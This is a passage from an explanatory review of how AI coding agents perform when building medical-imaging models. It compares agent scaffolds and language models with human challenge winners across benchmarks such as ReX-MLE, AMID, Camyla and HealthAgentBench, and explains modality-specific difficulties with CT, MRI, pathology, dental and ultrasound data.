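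Kenia and colleagues conclude that the agents lack domain knowledge and are also fundamentally unable to do the engineering. The Dice scores of exactly zero partly support this conclusion. Such a score often points to a fault in how a program reads, aligns or saves its images, which a report about network designs would not fix.

A worse score does not necessarily mean poor engineering. Competition winners often combine many large models, and an agent with limited time could run out of it trying to copy the full method. It might do better with one simple model. An experienced engineer with the same deadline might also do better by ignoring parts of the report.

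Some of the changes are probably also due to chance. The competition on detecting cancer in pathology images had no report, but it still has a second set of scores. If the agents really received no report, R&D-Agent's rise from 0.981 to 0.993 came only from running it again. On harder tasks, where one bug can reduce a score to zero, repeated runs could differ much more.

The word "fundamentally" also now seems too strong. Kenia and colleagues ran these tests in 2025, mainly with GPT-5. The newer agents in Cao and colleagues' study had no solution report, skills or human help, yet their median program reached 95% of nnU-Net's Dice score on 2D tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and Cao and colleagues used an nnU-Net they had trained themselves as the baseline, not a winning competition entry. Still, the results suggest that much of the engineering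 gap was specific to the 2025 experiment's generation of models and scaffolds. That experiment does show that a written strategy is of little use to an agent that can't implement it.

### A workflow with a researcher in the loop

Moris and Orlando combined most of these kinds of help in a workflow published in August 2026. It uses Claude Sonnet 4 inside the coding tool Claude Code. Each of the workflow's skills is a prompt template with a fixed objective, inputs, outputs and limits.

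The agent works in three stages. It first studies the task, reviews published methods and writes a development plan that marks uncertain choices as hypotheses to test. It then writes the task-specific code within a shared training framework. Finally, it proposes experiments, starting with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and augmentation, then moving on to choices such as the network design. A researcher starts each skill, reviews its output, and launches and monitors the training runs. Moris and Orlando report that nobody had to edit the generated modelling code.

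They submitted models to three public leaderboards:

| Task | Measure | Workflow | First place | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, tissue segmentation | Macro Dice | 0.691 | 0.783 | 6th of 15 |
| PUMA, nuclei detection | Macro-F1 | 0.624 | 0.658 | 6th of 15 |
| MILK10k, skin lesions | Macro-F1 | 0.490 | 0.609 | 31st of 125 |

PUMA is a pathology challenge. The MILK10k rank counts only methods that used no external data. These results are respectable, especially since ReX-MLE's unaided agents scored close to zero on the PUMA tasks with GPT-5, which is newer than Claude Sonnet 4. The guidance, the shared code and the researcher probably explain much of that difference, although the workflow also had more time and a different test set.

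Published methods gave the agent a useful starting point, but it still had to adapt them to the data. The literature-based plans were often right about training settings. The network design needed the most revision, and those revisions brought the largest gains. In PUMA nuclei detection, the validation score rose from 0.467 to 0.717 in the experiments after the learning-rate and augmentation tests. The need for such revisions may partly explain why the winners' reports helped the agents so little in the earlier study.

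Moris and Orlando's experiments don't show which part of the workflow produced the results. They used one random seed per experiment, did not test versions with a component removed, and did not report how often the researcher rejected or changed a proposal. The two to seven days they give for each model are elapsed time, not hours of human work, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how much of a specialist's time the workflow would save. Removing human approval made no difference in Helmsman, but a researcher may contribute more when a project is open-ended.

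### How guidance changes the meaning of a score

With heavy guidance, a score mostly measures execution, meaning how well an agent can follow a plan, fill in a template and fix its errors. With light guidance, the agent must also decide what to do, so the score measures planning as well. M3Bench's 94% therefore mainly measures execution. Cao and colleagues' results are better evidence of planning because their agents had to choose the method and write the pipeline themselves.

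The better kind of score depends on the purpose. A company that builds the same type of model for many hospitals can afford to have experts write detailed instructions once, so a heavily guided benchmark would be a fair test of its agent. A benchmark with little guidance would be a better test for a clinician who types one sentence, because an agent that needs an expert to list the steps for each new project does less to solve the shortage of experts that motivated this work.

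Detailed guidance can also lead an agent to repeat a mistake in the instructions. M3Builder's instructions specify a random split, such as 80% for training and 20% for testing, but don't mention keeping each patient's images together. This matters only if some patients have more than one image, which may be the case in M3Bench's 2D kidney CT dataset. An agent that followed the instructions there could put images from the same patient in both sets. An agent with less guidance might make the same mistake, but it would be free to split the data by patient instead.

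Li and colleagues warn that if a skill contains the answer to a specific task, the benchmark tests only whether the agent can follow instructions. They therefore reject skills that include task-specific file names, numbers or commands, and run every task both with and without the skills. Medical-imaging benchmarks could likewise run each task with and without their templates and listed steps. The difference between the scores would show a hospital how much preparation it would have to do itself.

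## How do agent-built imaging models compare with those of human competitors?

Human competitors still lead on most medical-imaging tasks, but between late 2025 and mid-2026 agents closed much of the gap. On a typical task in ReX-MLE, the best of three agents running GPT-5 reached about 40% of the winning team's score. A newer system running GPT-5.5 reached about 80% and matched or beat the winners on four of the 20 tasks. The newer language model and a better scaffold both contributed to the improvement, in proportions that vary widely by task.

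### From Kaggle medals to medical challenges

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for scoring agents against past competitions. The researchers, at OpenAI, chose 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent has 24 hours and one GPU to produce a file of predictions. Software then scores the file and works out where the agent would have placed on the final leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so for most competitions the researchers made a new test set, usually from a tenth of the public training data.

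The main score is the share of attempts that would have earned a medal. The medal thresholds depend on the number of teams. With 250 to 999 teams, for example, bronze goes to the top 100 and silver to the top 50. Earning a medal is a demanding standard, although the agents could often use methods that did not exist when the human teams competed.

The best agent in 2024 won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a scaffold that writes many versions of a program and keeps improving the most promising ones. When given eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions. Medal rates depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. Those two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements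 until time ran out. By late 2025, the medal rate of leading agents had risen to 50.67%, according to Kenia and colleagues.

That success carried over only partly to medicine. Kenia and colleagues tested AIDE and two newer scaffolds, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, on MLE-bench's medical competitions. ML-Master keeps several approaches open and divides its effort between improving the best and trying new ones, while R&D-Agent has one module that proposes ideas and another that implements them. On detecting cancer in pathology images, AIDE and ML-Master both beat the human reference AUROC of 0.983. On classifying skin lesions, the best agent without the winners' report reached 0.879, compared with a human score of 0.945. Some of the agents' segmentation scores were close to zero.

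### How ReX-MLE ranks an agent

ReX-MLE, which Kenia and colleagues released in December 2025, consists of 20 medical-imaging tasks from 10 competitions on Grand Challenge, a platform for such contests. The researchers looked for competitions with many participants (typically more than 200 registrations), licences that permit research, and public scoring code. Eleven tasks involve segmentation, five detection and two classification. The other two involve rating the quality of CT images and improving ultrasound images from a handheld device.

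Each agent has 24 hours on an H100 data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. It must deliver its predictions in the form a user would need, such as a 3D outline for every scan, whereas MLE-bench accepts a single table for every task. This change is sensible, but it means an agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of its model.

To rank an agent against the human entries, of which they use at most the ten best, Kenia and colleagues find its position on every metric in the challenge and average these positions. The agent's percentile is then

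$$\text{percentile} = 1 - \frac{\bar{r} - 1}{N}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean rank and $N$ is the number of human competitors. With ten competitors, an agent that comes first on everything gets 100%, and one that comes behind all ten on everything has a rank of 11 and gets 0%.

R&D-Agent's best result was on PANTHER Task 2, which involves outlining tumours on MRI scans. It ranked 9, 9, 1, 6 and 1 on the five metrics, giving it a mean rank of 26/5 = 5.2 and a percentile of 1 − 4.2/10 = 58%. But its Dice score was 0.28, about half the winner's 0.53. Its percentile was as high as 58% mainly because it ranked first on two error measures. One of these, the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, measures how far apart the predicted and true boundaries are, leaving out the most extreme points. An agent can therefore reach a middling percentile with outlines that few radiologists would accept.

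The formula also distinguishes poorly between low-scoring agents. On a task that involves finding a region of blood vessels on MRI, ML-Master's boxes overlapped the correct ones by 0.69 and R&D-Agent's by 0.19, but both agents scored 14%. And because only the ten best human entries count, an agent that placed 40th of 500 teams on every metric would score 0% in ReX-MLE, although it would earn a silver medal under MLE-bench's rules.

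The team that won ISLES'22, a challenge on outlining stroke damage, had a mean rank of 3.5 because other teams beat it on individual metrics. Kenia and colleagues list that team at 100%, but an agent with the same ranks would get 75%.

### The first results

The three scaffolds did badly with GPT-5. Of 60 runs, 32 scored 0% and three more produced no valid submission. Most of the zeros were real failures, not a side effect of comparing agents with only the best teams. In SEG.A, a challenge on outlining the aorta, the agents' Dice scores were 0.02 or less, compared with 0.92 for the winner.

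Kenia and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with 72 hours instead of 24:

| Scaffold | All 20 tasks, 24 hours | Four tasks, 24 hours | The same four, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 9.05% | 16.7% | 6.25% |
| ML-Master | 4.53% | 0% | 14.5% |
| R&D-Agent | 12.15% | 25% | 33.25% |

With the extra time, two scaffolds improved slightly and AIDE did worse. AIDE's score for rating CT image quality fell from 2.62 to 2.24, even with three times as long to work on the task. This drop is probably chance variation between runs, and the other scaffolds' gains could be partly chance too.

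Changing the language model had a larger effect than is apparent from the percentiles. On stroke damage, ML-Master's Dice score was 0.00 with GPT-5, 0.46 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.65 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while the competition winner scored 0.79. An outline that scores 0.65 finds much of the damage, whereas one that scores 0.00 finds none. Kenia and colleagues still call such differences secondary, because even the best of these runs reached only the 25th percentile. No language model was best on every task. On CT image quality, AIDE did much better with Gemini than with Claude, and ML-Master produced no valid result with Claude.

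The logs contain some clues to the failures. The agents typically used only 10% to 20% of the GPU's memory and ran one experiment at a time, whereas an experienced engineer would train larger models or run several at once. Kenia and colleagues also had GPT-5 look for evidence of 13 practices that earlier research had linked to winning biomedical competitions. R&D-Agent followed the most, though following a practice doesn't mean doing it well. All three scaffolds scored at or near zero for combining several models, tuning augmentation, and using outside data or pretrained weights, and a team that skipped all of these would struggle in most imaging competitions.

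### How AMID works

Kenia and colleagues presented ReX-MLE at a conference in July 2026. The same month, Liu and colleagues released AMID, a scaffold for medical imaging that scored far better on the same tasks. AMID runs several coding agents at once under a manager program.

It first profiles the data without training anything. It reads the task files, samples the images, and records details such as the spacing between slices, how rare each class is, and whether several images could come from one patient. It also records whether a higher or lower score is better and what files the submission must contain. All the agents use this profile, so they don't each have to work out the same facts.

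AMID next plans a set of method lanes, each a way of solving the task. For a segmentation task, one lane might use nnU-Net and another might adapt a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. For each lane, AMID explains why the method should suit the data and lists the code it needs, the compute training is likely to take and the ways it could fail. AMID searches for these methods in a library of medical-imaging software and a registry of foundation models. It gives low priority to methods that exist only as published papers, since the agents need code they can run.

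During the exploration stage, agents try the lanes in parallel, each in its own copy of the project. They save every attempt and notes on what went wrong in shared files, so other agents can reuse working code or avoid known mistakes. When the lanes stop improving, the manager selects the strongest and sometimes keeps another that is nearly as good.

In the refinement stage, agents work on those few candidates for the remaining time. Some tune the leading model or combine several versions of it, some repair attempts that have good scores but invalid files, and some assemble the final submission.

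In both stages, the independent reviewer examines a frozen copy of the code outside the session of the agent that wrote it, and checks the data split, the metric and the prediction files. It also rejects incomplete runs and copies of earlier submissions. The agents can still use a rejected attempt to diagnose a problem, but the manager cannot use its score to select a method. Excluding these scores matters because a search through many attempts tends to favour the highest score, which a faulty split or metric can easily produce.

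For DENTEX, a challenge on finding abnormal teeth in panoramic dental X-rays, the search ended with a two-part solution. A compact, widely used object detector draws boxes around the teeth, and a set of rules then assigns each box a quadrant and a tooth number based on the regular order of teeth along the jaw. A general detector treats tooth 14 and tooth 15 as unrelated categories, so without the rules it would have to learn from examples how position determines a tooth's number.

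### What AMID scored

AMID, running GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Codex, produced valid results on all 20 tasks. It beat the best of the three older agents on 19 and tied on the other. These eight tasks cover the range:

| Task | Best older agent | AMID | Winning human entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENTEX, abnormal teeth (average precision) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| CellSeg, cells under a microscope (F1) | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
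| CT image quality (correlation score) | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| SEG.A, aorta (Dice) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| PUMA, tissue types (Dice) | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| PANTHER Task 1, tumours (Dice) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| TopCoW, brain arteries on CT (accuracy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Ultrasound enhancement (local correlation) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

The fourth task on which AMID matched or beat the winner was a PUMA challenge on finding ten types of cell nuclei, where AMID's F1 score was 0.28 and the winner's was 0.27. Over all 20 tasks, AMID's median score was 80% of the human one. The median for the three older agents was 39%, even when taking the best of their scores on each task.

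These ratios are approximate because the human teams were scored on the original hidden test sets and the agents on part of the public training data. The agents also had less data to train on. Liu and colleagues don't convert AMID's scores into ReX-MLE percentiles, so its exact gain over the older agents' 4.53% to 12.15% is unknown. AMID's lead doesn't come from better hardware, because its GPU, which had 48 GB of memory, was less powerful than the one the older agents used.

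The two-stage search selects methods by their early scores, so it will tend to miss any that start slowly. This weakness appeared in ultrasound enhancement, where methods that train two competing networks, one to create images and one to evaluate them, improved slowly and erratically at first. The agents dropped them for a more stable method that gave poor results. Liu and colleagues believe the task needs longer, closely monitored training. A person who knew the field might have kept one of the slower methods going.

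### How much comes from the model and how much from the scaffold?

AMID had both a newer model and a new scaffold, so the main results can't separate the two. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the older scaffolds with GPT-5.5 on three tasks. The GPT-5 rows in this table come from Kenia and colleagues:

| Scaffold and model | DENTEX (average precision) | PUMA tissue (Dice) | TopCoW arteries on MRI (accuracy) |
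|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-5 | 0.09 | Failed | 0.33 |
| AIDE, GPT-5.5 | 0.08 | 0.39 | Failed |
| ML-Master, GPT-5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| ML-Master, GPT-5.5 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5.5 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| AMID, GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| AMID, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

On PUMA, nearly all of the improvement came from the newer model, which raised R&D-Agent's score from 0.00 to 0.52 without a change of scaffold. AMID added only another 0.04. With Claude Opus 4.8, AMID reached 0.64, closer to the 0.69 that Moris and Orlando's supervised workflow scored on the official test.

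The opposite happened on DENTEX. The older scaffolds did no better with GPT-5.5, staying between 0.06 and 0.08, while AMID reached 0.49. (Kenia and colleagues give R&D-Agent's earlier score as 0.09 in one table and 0.00 in another, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.) The model still matters here, since AMID's score fell by half when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

Liu and colleagues argue that this comparison rules out weak baselines as an explanation for AMID's lead. That holds for DENTEX but not for PUMA, where scores from an older model made the lead look more than ten times as large as it was. Other tasks in the main results may have the same problem. A newer model alone can raise a Dice score from zero to 0.52, so the older scaffolds might also have improved greatly on SEG.A or stroke damage with one, but nobody has tested this.

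AMID's scaffold includes many agents working in parallel, a registry of pretrained models, the reviewer, and Codex or Claude Code underneath. Liu and colleagues did not remove these parts one at a time to measure their separate effects. They also say that AMID uses many tokens, and the older scaffolds may have had much less language-model computation.

The most useful missing comparison is between AMID and Codex alone, with the same model and time limit. Cao and colleagues found that plain coding agents came close to nnU-Net on 2D segmentation, so such an agent might achieve much of what AMID does. On DENTEX, it would have to discover the rules about tooth order without AMID's planning, which seems less likely but still possible.

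### Beating published methods

*Camyla* compares an agent system with methods from the literature, which are easier to beat than a team that has spent months on one challenge. It uses CamylaBench, the set of 31 segmentation datasets from 2025. *Camyla* first trains 14 established network designs, including nnU-Net, and takes the best one on each dataset as the baseline. The agent system, also called Camyla, then has to invent a better network. It wins on a dataset if its network's Dice score is more than 0.5 percentage points above the baseline's, or if the two scores are within 0.5 points and its network's boundary error is smaller.

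Camyla won on 22 of 31 datasets when Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the ideas and on 18 when DeepSeek V3.2 did. The average gains in Dice were small, at 1.2 points with Claude and 1.9 with DeepSeek. One lung dataset, on which Dice rose by about 18 points, accounts for half of the gain with Claude and a third of the gain with DeepSeek. The researchers used that dataset and four others while developing the system. On the remaining 26, the average gains were about half a point with Claude and one point with DeepSeek.

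Some of Camyla's advantage may be luck, because the comparison uses the best of the networks it tried on each dataset, an average of 17 in one run and 28 in the other. Even if 28 networks were equally good, the top scorer would usually look slightly better than a typical one. The search was also expensive, with about 87 GPU-hours per dataset and $23 to $26 for the language models. But it produced networks that are probably a little better than standard ones on many datasets, which few human researchers manage so regularly.

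Other agents did less well than Camyla with the same software tools. Camyla's two runs won on 18 and 14 of the 26 datasets kept out of development. The best of six rival configurations, Claude Code with the MiniMax 2.5 model, won on 12 and completed only 15. No rival completed more than 18. The networks that rivals finished often differed from the ones they had planned. This happened on 14 datasets for Claude Code with MiniMax 2.5 and on four for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.

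Newer models can match many published results without such an elaborate search. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 36 prediction tasks from papers that each introduced a deep-learning method in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or a related journal. For each attempt, the agent wrote one script that had to run within 30 minutes, without a GPU or pretrained weights.

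Ellington and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a trivial guess and the published model an agent's script closed. If always guessing the most common class scores 0.50 and the published model scores 0.90, a script that scores 0.88 closes 0.38/0.40 = 95% of the gap. The median across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the typical script did at least as well as the published model. About one attempt in eight produced no usable score, but counting those attempts as zero does not change the median.

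The tasks come from the physical and life sciences rather than medical imaging, and the scripts had to run without a GPU, so the results are weak evidence of how Claude Opus 5 would do on a 3D scan. They do show that a published score can be easy to beat. Some of the papers had probably compared their method with weak alternatives. In a competition, by contrast, every team tries to beat the current leader, so ReX-MLE's human scores are a harder test of an agent than most published baselines.

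### Biomedical benchmarks without a human ranking

Two other benchmarks cover biomedical model-building more broadly. BioML-bench has 24 tasks. BioXArena has 76 tasks in nine areas, from DNA sequences to imaging, and most of the tasks combine several types of data. An agent has two hours per task and no internet access. BioXArena converts every metric to a scale from 0 to 1 and scores failed runs as zero, so its scores don't show how an agent compares with people.

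In *BioDyad*, Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues (2026) ran several scaffolds on BioXArena with the same language model, GPT-5.6-sol, which helps show how the choice of scaffold affects results. Their own system, BioDyad, looks up biomedical evidence before writing each program, tests the program in a trial run that takes little compute before training it fully, and keeps a record of which ideas worked. MLEvolve searches over programs without the biomedical evidence, and Biomni is a general biomedical agent with its own data and tools. The benchmark's own harness has neither a program search nor a biomedical memory.

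| System | All 76 tasks | Imaging tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BioDyad | 0.738 | 0.666 |
| MLEvolve | 0.715 | 0.673 |
| BioXArena harness | 0.685 | 0.714 |
| Biomni | 0.605 | 0.702 |
| First attempt only | 0.472 | 0.500 |

BioDyad did best overall, but on imaging it ranked below the much simpler harness. The differences between the four full systems on imaging are small enough that chance might explain them. The time limit may also matter, because imaging models are slow to train and a scaffold that tries many programs in two hours can give each only a short run. AMID had 24 hours per task, which gives a broad search more time to find a good model. Every full system beat a single attempt by a much larger margin. Only 68% of first attempts produced a valid submission, so being able to fix errors seems to matter more on these tasks than the design of the search.

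Agents in *AutoMedBench* run existing models rather than build their own, although it is sometimes grouped with these benchmarks. *Towards Medical AutoResearch*, the project's website from UC Santa Cruz and NVIDIA, states that agents may run pretrained weights but may not train or fine-tune anything. They still have to choose a suitable model, prepare the images and deliver the predictions, with more or less help depending on the difficulty level, and a run takes 33 turns on average. A high score is evidence that an agent can use an existing model, which would be the more common task for many hospitals.

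## Why are some imaging modalities harder for agents than others?

Each imaging modality has its own engineering requirements, and a pipeline that misses one can score close to zero. Difficulty also varies within a modality. On ReX-MLE's CT tasks, AMID reached between 45% and 100% of the winning human score, depending on what the model had to find and how the challenge scored the results.

### Spacing, brightness and memory in CT and MRI

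A CT or MRI scan is a grid of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels, and voxels often aren't cubes. If each voxel is 0.7 mm wide but the slices are 5 mm apart, a round tumour 10 mm across covers about 14 voxels in width but only two slices in depth. On a scanner with 1 mm slices, the same tumour is ten slices deep. A neural network receives the grid without the voxel dimensions, so it would have to learn two shapes for the same tumour. Pipelines avoid this by resampling every scan to a common spacing. They must also convert each predicted outline back to the original grid. If an agent skips that step, a good model can get a Dice score near zero.

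Brightness needs similar care. CT measures density on a fixed scale, from about −1,000 units for air through 0 for water to well over 1,000 for dense bone. If a program converts a range of 4,000 units into the 256 grey levels of an ordinary picture, each level covers about 16 units, and a tumour that differs from the surrounding tissue by 20 or 30 units almost disappears. Pipelines therefore keep only the part of the range that matters for the organ being studied. Ordinary MRI has no fixed scale, so a pipeline usually standardises each scan separately.

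Memory is the other constraint. A CT volume of 512 by 512 by 300 voxels contains

$$512 \times 512 \times 300 = 78{,}643{,}200 \text{ voxels}$$

At four bytes per voxel, that is 315 MB, which any modern GPU can hold. But if a network's first layer produces 32 versions of the volume, its output takes 10 GB. Training has to keep each layer's output in memory until the weight updates are computed. Four such layers at full resolution would need 40 GB of the 48 GB on AMID's GPU for a single scan, before counting the network's other layers.

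The usual solution is to train on patches. A cube of 128 voxels on each side has about 2.1 million voxels, and the same four layers need only 1.1 GB for it. If the tumour is small, most patches from the scan won't contain any of it, so the pipeline has to select the ones that do more often than random sampling would. To make predictions, the pipeline moves the patch across the scan in overlapping steps and merges the results.

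Some kinds of brain MRI need a long chain of corrections before any training starts. For diffusion MRI, which traces nerve fibres, software corrects distortions and head movement, rotates the recorded scan directions to match, and aligns the result with an ordinary structural scan. *NeuroAgent* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open language models on writing such preprocessing scripts, with 33 cases per model. GPT-oss wrote valid Python every time but passed all the checks in only 24 cases. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, passed 28. The most common problem among capable models was breaking the rules for a particular step, such as those for tool settings, file names and scan-direction labels, so an agent can know the right tool and still prepare the data wrongly.

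### nnU-Net and the agents that overlooked it

nnU-Net makes most of these decisions automatically. It builds on the U-Net, a network whose first half shrinks the image to capture its overall layout and whose second half restores the detail, with direct links that carry fine detail from one half to the other. nnU-Net starts by recording the size, spacing and brightness of the training scans. Fixed rules then turn these measurements into a common spacing, a way of scaling brightness, a patch size that fits the GPU and a network of suitable depth. It normally trains on five different splits of the data and combines the resulting models.

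An agent that writes its own segmentation code has to get the whole pipeline right itself. Kenia and colleagues report that the three scaffolds they tested often overlooked nnU-Net, a free segmentation framework with more than 5,000 citations. They argue that the agents could find such methods but couldn't judge whether a task was truly 3D, or whether the data and hardware were sufficient. The scaffolds also had no built-in support for medical file formats.

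The results fit this account. With GPT-5, the three scaffolds scored close to zero on the aorta and stroke tasks. AMID, which used an nnU-Net-style pipeline, nearly matched the human winner on the aorta and reached a Dice score of 0.71 on stroke damage. However, AMID also had a newer language model, and one of the older scaffolds came close to it on the stroke task after switching to Claude. Overlooking nnU-Net probably hurt the agents mainly because they couldn't write a sound replacement.

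Cao and colleagues found that newer agents can often do without it, although their agents fell further behind nnU-Net on 3D scans than on 2D images. This would make sense if spacing and patches are the hard part, but those agents also had no GPU. nnU-Net isn't the upper limit, since both runs of *Camyla* had higher aggregate Dice scores than a system that automatically tunes nnU-Net's design choices.

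### Tiles and stains in pathology

A colour slide of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels has ten billion pixels and three colour values for each:

$$100{,}000 \times 100{,}000 \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 30 \text{ GB}$$

The file on disk is much smaller because it is compressed, so a program may not crash until it tries to open the whole image. Converting the values to the four-byte numbers that networks commonly use raises the total to 120 GB before the first layer runs, which is more than the 80 GB of memory on the GPUs in ReX-MLE. Cutting the slide into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels gives about 153,000 tiles of 0.2 MB each. The pipeline then has to skip the blank tiles, process the rest and put the results back in the right places.

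Pathology slides also vary in colour. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes, usually pink and purple, whose shades depend on the chemicals, the scanner and the age of the slide. A model trained on one laboratory's slides may learn that laboratory's shades instead of the shapes of the cells. Pipelines counter this by standardising the colours or varying them at random during training. Moris and Orlando report that their agent-built model for MIDOG25, a pathology challenge that tests how models handle this variation, generalised without any dedicated method for adapting to new sources.

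The older agents scored zero or failed outright on PUMA tissue segmentation. Kenia and colleagues suggest they couldn't handle gigapixel slides, but a fault in the code or the output files seems more likely, especially since the same scaffolds did far better with GPT-5.5. One of AMID's PUMA pipelines fed its network the full image as well as crops, which would hardly be possible with ten billion pixels, so the PUMA images are probably much smaller regions cut from slides.

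AMID scored 0.56 on both PUMA tissue tasks using foundation models trained on pathology slides. For one task, it left UNI unchanged and trained only small networks on its output for each image patch. For the other, it also retrained the last part of Phikon-v2. This is a sensible approach when a challenge supplies few labelled images. But older scaffolds scored nearly as high with the same language model, so the foundation models may have added little to the score.

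### Vessels, teeth and ultrasound

Other tasks are hard because they depend on facts about anatomy or physics that a standard network doesn't take into account. One task in TopCoW, a challenge on the ring of arteries at the base of the brain, is to identify which connections in the ring are present, since many people lack one or more. AMID outlined the arteries fairly well, with mean Dice scores of 0.63 on CT and 0.76 on MRI. But its accuracy on the connections at the front of the ring was only 0.33 on CT and 0.46 on MRI, and at the back it was 0.17 on MRI.

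An outline can have a high Dice score and still miss a connection between arteries. Suppose a small connecting artery covers 100 voxels and the model misses only the five where it joins the next artery. The Dice score for that artery is (2 × 95)/(95 + 100) = 0.97, but software that traces the vessels will treat the connection as absent because of the gap. R&D-Agent's outlines on MRI show this problem. Their mean Dice score was 0.73, but their error in the number of separate pieces was 5.5, compared with 0.05 for the winning team. When the challenge's software was used to identify the front connections from those outlines, only 8% were right.

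On CT, AMID stopped trying to read the connections and used one fixed pattern for every patient. Several AIDE and ML-Master runs also scored exactly one third, so those agents may have done the same.

Reading dental X-rays requires a different kind of anatomical knowledge, because a tooth's number depends mostly on its position. In DENTEX, AIDE's average precision was 0.17 for the quadrant and only 0.05 for the tooth number. A detection counts as correct under this metric only if both its location and its label are right.

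AMID, which uses rules about the order of teeth, beat the winning team. The two had almost the same average recall (0.68), so AMID's lead probably came from more accurate or better-ranked labels rather than from finding more teeth. The ordering rules may be the main reason for that lead, but Liu and colleagues did not test the detector without them.

Ultrasound produced AMID's worst result. Ultrasound images have a grainy texture called speckle, which arises when echoes from many tiny structures interfere with one another. Speckle looks like random noise, but it depends on the tissue and the probe, so a pipeline can't simply blur it away. The USenhance challenge asks for a model that turns images from a handheld device into images like those from a high-end machine:

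| Measure | Best older agent | AMID | Winning human entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local correlation (1 is perfect) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Structural similarity (1 is perfect) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | 16.2 | 17.1 | 30.7 |

The last row implies a typical error per pixel of roughly 14% of the brightness range for AMID and 3% for the winners. Kenia and colleagues looked at the older agents' images and concluded that the agents had treated the task as a change of visual style and ignored the statistics of speckle. AMID may also have hurt the texture by rejecting slow-training methods early. Poor alignment is another possible cause. If the two images in a training pair don't line up exactly, a model that minimises the error at each pixel learns to produce a blur, which local correlation penalises heavily. Liu and colleagues list alignment checks as a requirement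 for such data but don't report whether misalignment affected this result.

### HealthAgentBench

HealthAgentBench, built by Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, tests newer language models on several modalities. Their group is separate from the AMID team. The October 2026 version has 75 tasks in nine categories, each with its own environment. An agent works in a terminal, a text window for running commands, with real patient data and standard analysis software. The instructions state the goal and the output format but leave the method to the agent. The agent has no web access and must finish within a time limit of one to two hours, depending on the category. Each agent gets one scored attempt per task, graded pass or fail.

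Claude Code with Opus 5.5 passed 43 tasks (57.3%). GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, and Sonnet 5.5, in Claude Code, each passed 38 (50.7%). The other three agents passed between 24 and 31. The results differ greatly by category:

| Category | Requirement for a pass | Opus 5.5 | All six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a new diagnosis | Match a baseline's AUROC | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Predicting cancer survival | Beat two baselines on three measures | 5 of 5 | 83% |
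| Marking tumour areas on a slide | F1 score of at least 0.90 | 9 of 10 | 77% |
| Correcting chest X-ray reports | No significant errors | 5 of 10 | 48% |
| Clinical calculations from records | Every answer right | 6 of 6 | 44% |
| Picking slides that contain tumour | All eight slides right | 5 of 10 | 35% |
| Finding errors in records | Every planted error found | 4 of 8 | 31% |
| Finding abnormalities on chest CT | Every finding right | 2 of 10 | 20% |
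| Finding knee injuries on MRI | All six answers right | 2 of 10 | 10% |

Only the first two categories require an agent to build a predictive model, and both use patient records rather than images. The six agents passed 55 of 66 attempts in these two categories (83%), compared with 38% in the other seven. GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 tasks in the first two categories.

In the first category, an agent receives hospital patients' medical histories and has to predict who will get a first diagnosis of a condition such as lupus or pancreatic cancer within a year. To pass, its model must rank patients at least as well as a standard baseline model built on counts of past medical events, so the difficulty depends on how well the baseline does. Sonnet 5.5 passed on high blood pressure with an AUROC of 0.75 because the baseline had 0.67, but failed on pancreatic cancer with 0.90 because the baseline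 had 0.92.

The survival tasks cover five cancers. In all 30 attempts, the agent's model ranked patients by risk better than both baselines. Five attempts still failed, all on a measure that also depends on how accurately the model predicts when patients die. Agents seem to find it easier to rank patients by risk than to predict how long each will live, which fits the calibration problem in Auto-MD-bench.

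The CT and MRI tasks measure a different skill, because the agent has to read the scans itself, without a GPU or labelled scans for training. A low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent could build a good CT model. In the attempts the Microsoft team reviewed, agents loaded the scans and displayed the right slices without difficulty, but still disagreed with the reference answers. One agent got five of six findings right on a chest CT and failed because it missed a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. The reference answers come from radiology reports that nobody independently reviewed for the benchmark, so some disagreements may come from errors in the reference answers.

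Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (*ABRA*, 2026) tested more directly whether agents struggle to see the abnormality or to use the software. They gave ten language models control of a radiology viewer and asked them to outline lung nodules on CT. When a simulated detector told the agents where the nodule was, their average scores were between 0.69 and 1.00. When they had to find it in the images themselves, they scored between 0.00 and 0.25. They still operated the viewer almost without error, so the problem, at least for these models, was seeing the nodule.

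An agent that trains a network to find nodules doesn't have to find them itself, which helps explain how AMID could do well on scans that a language model reads badly. But an agent that reads scans badly has more trouble noticing when its trained model outlines the wrong thing.

### Modality, file format, training time or metric?

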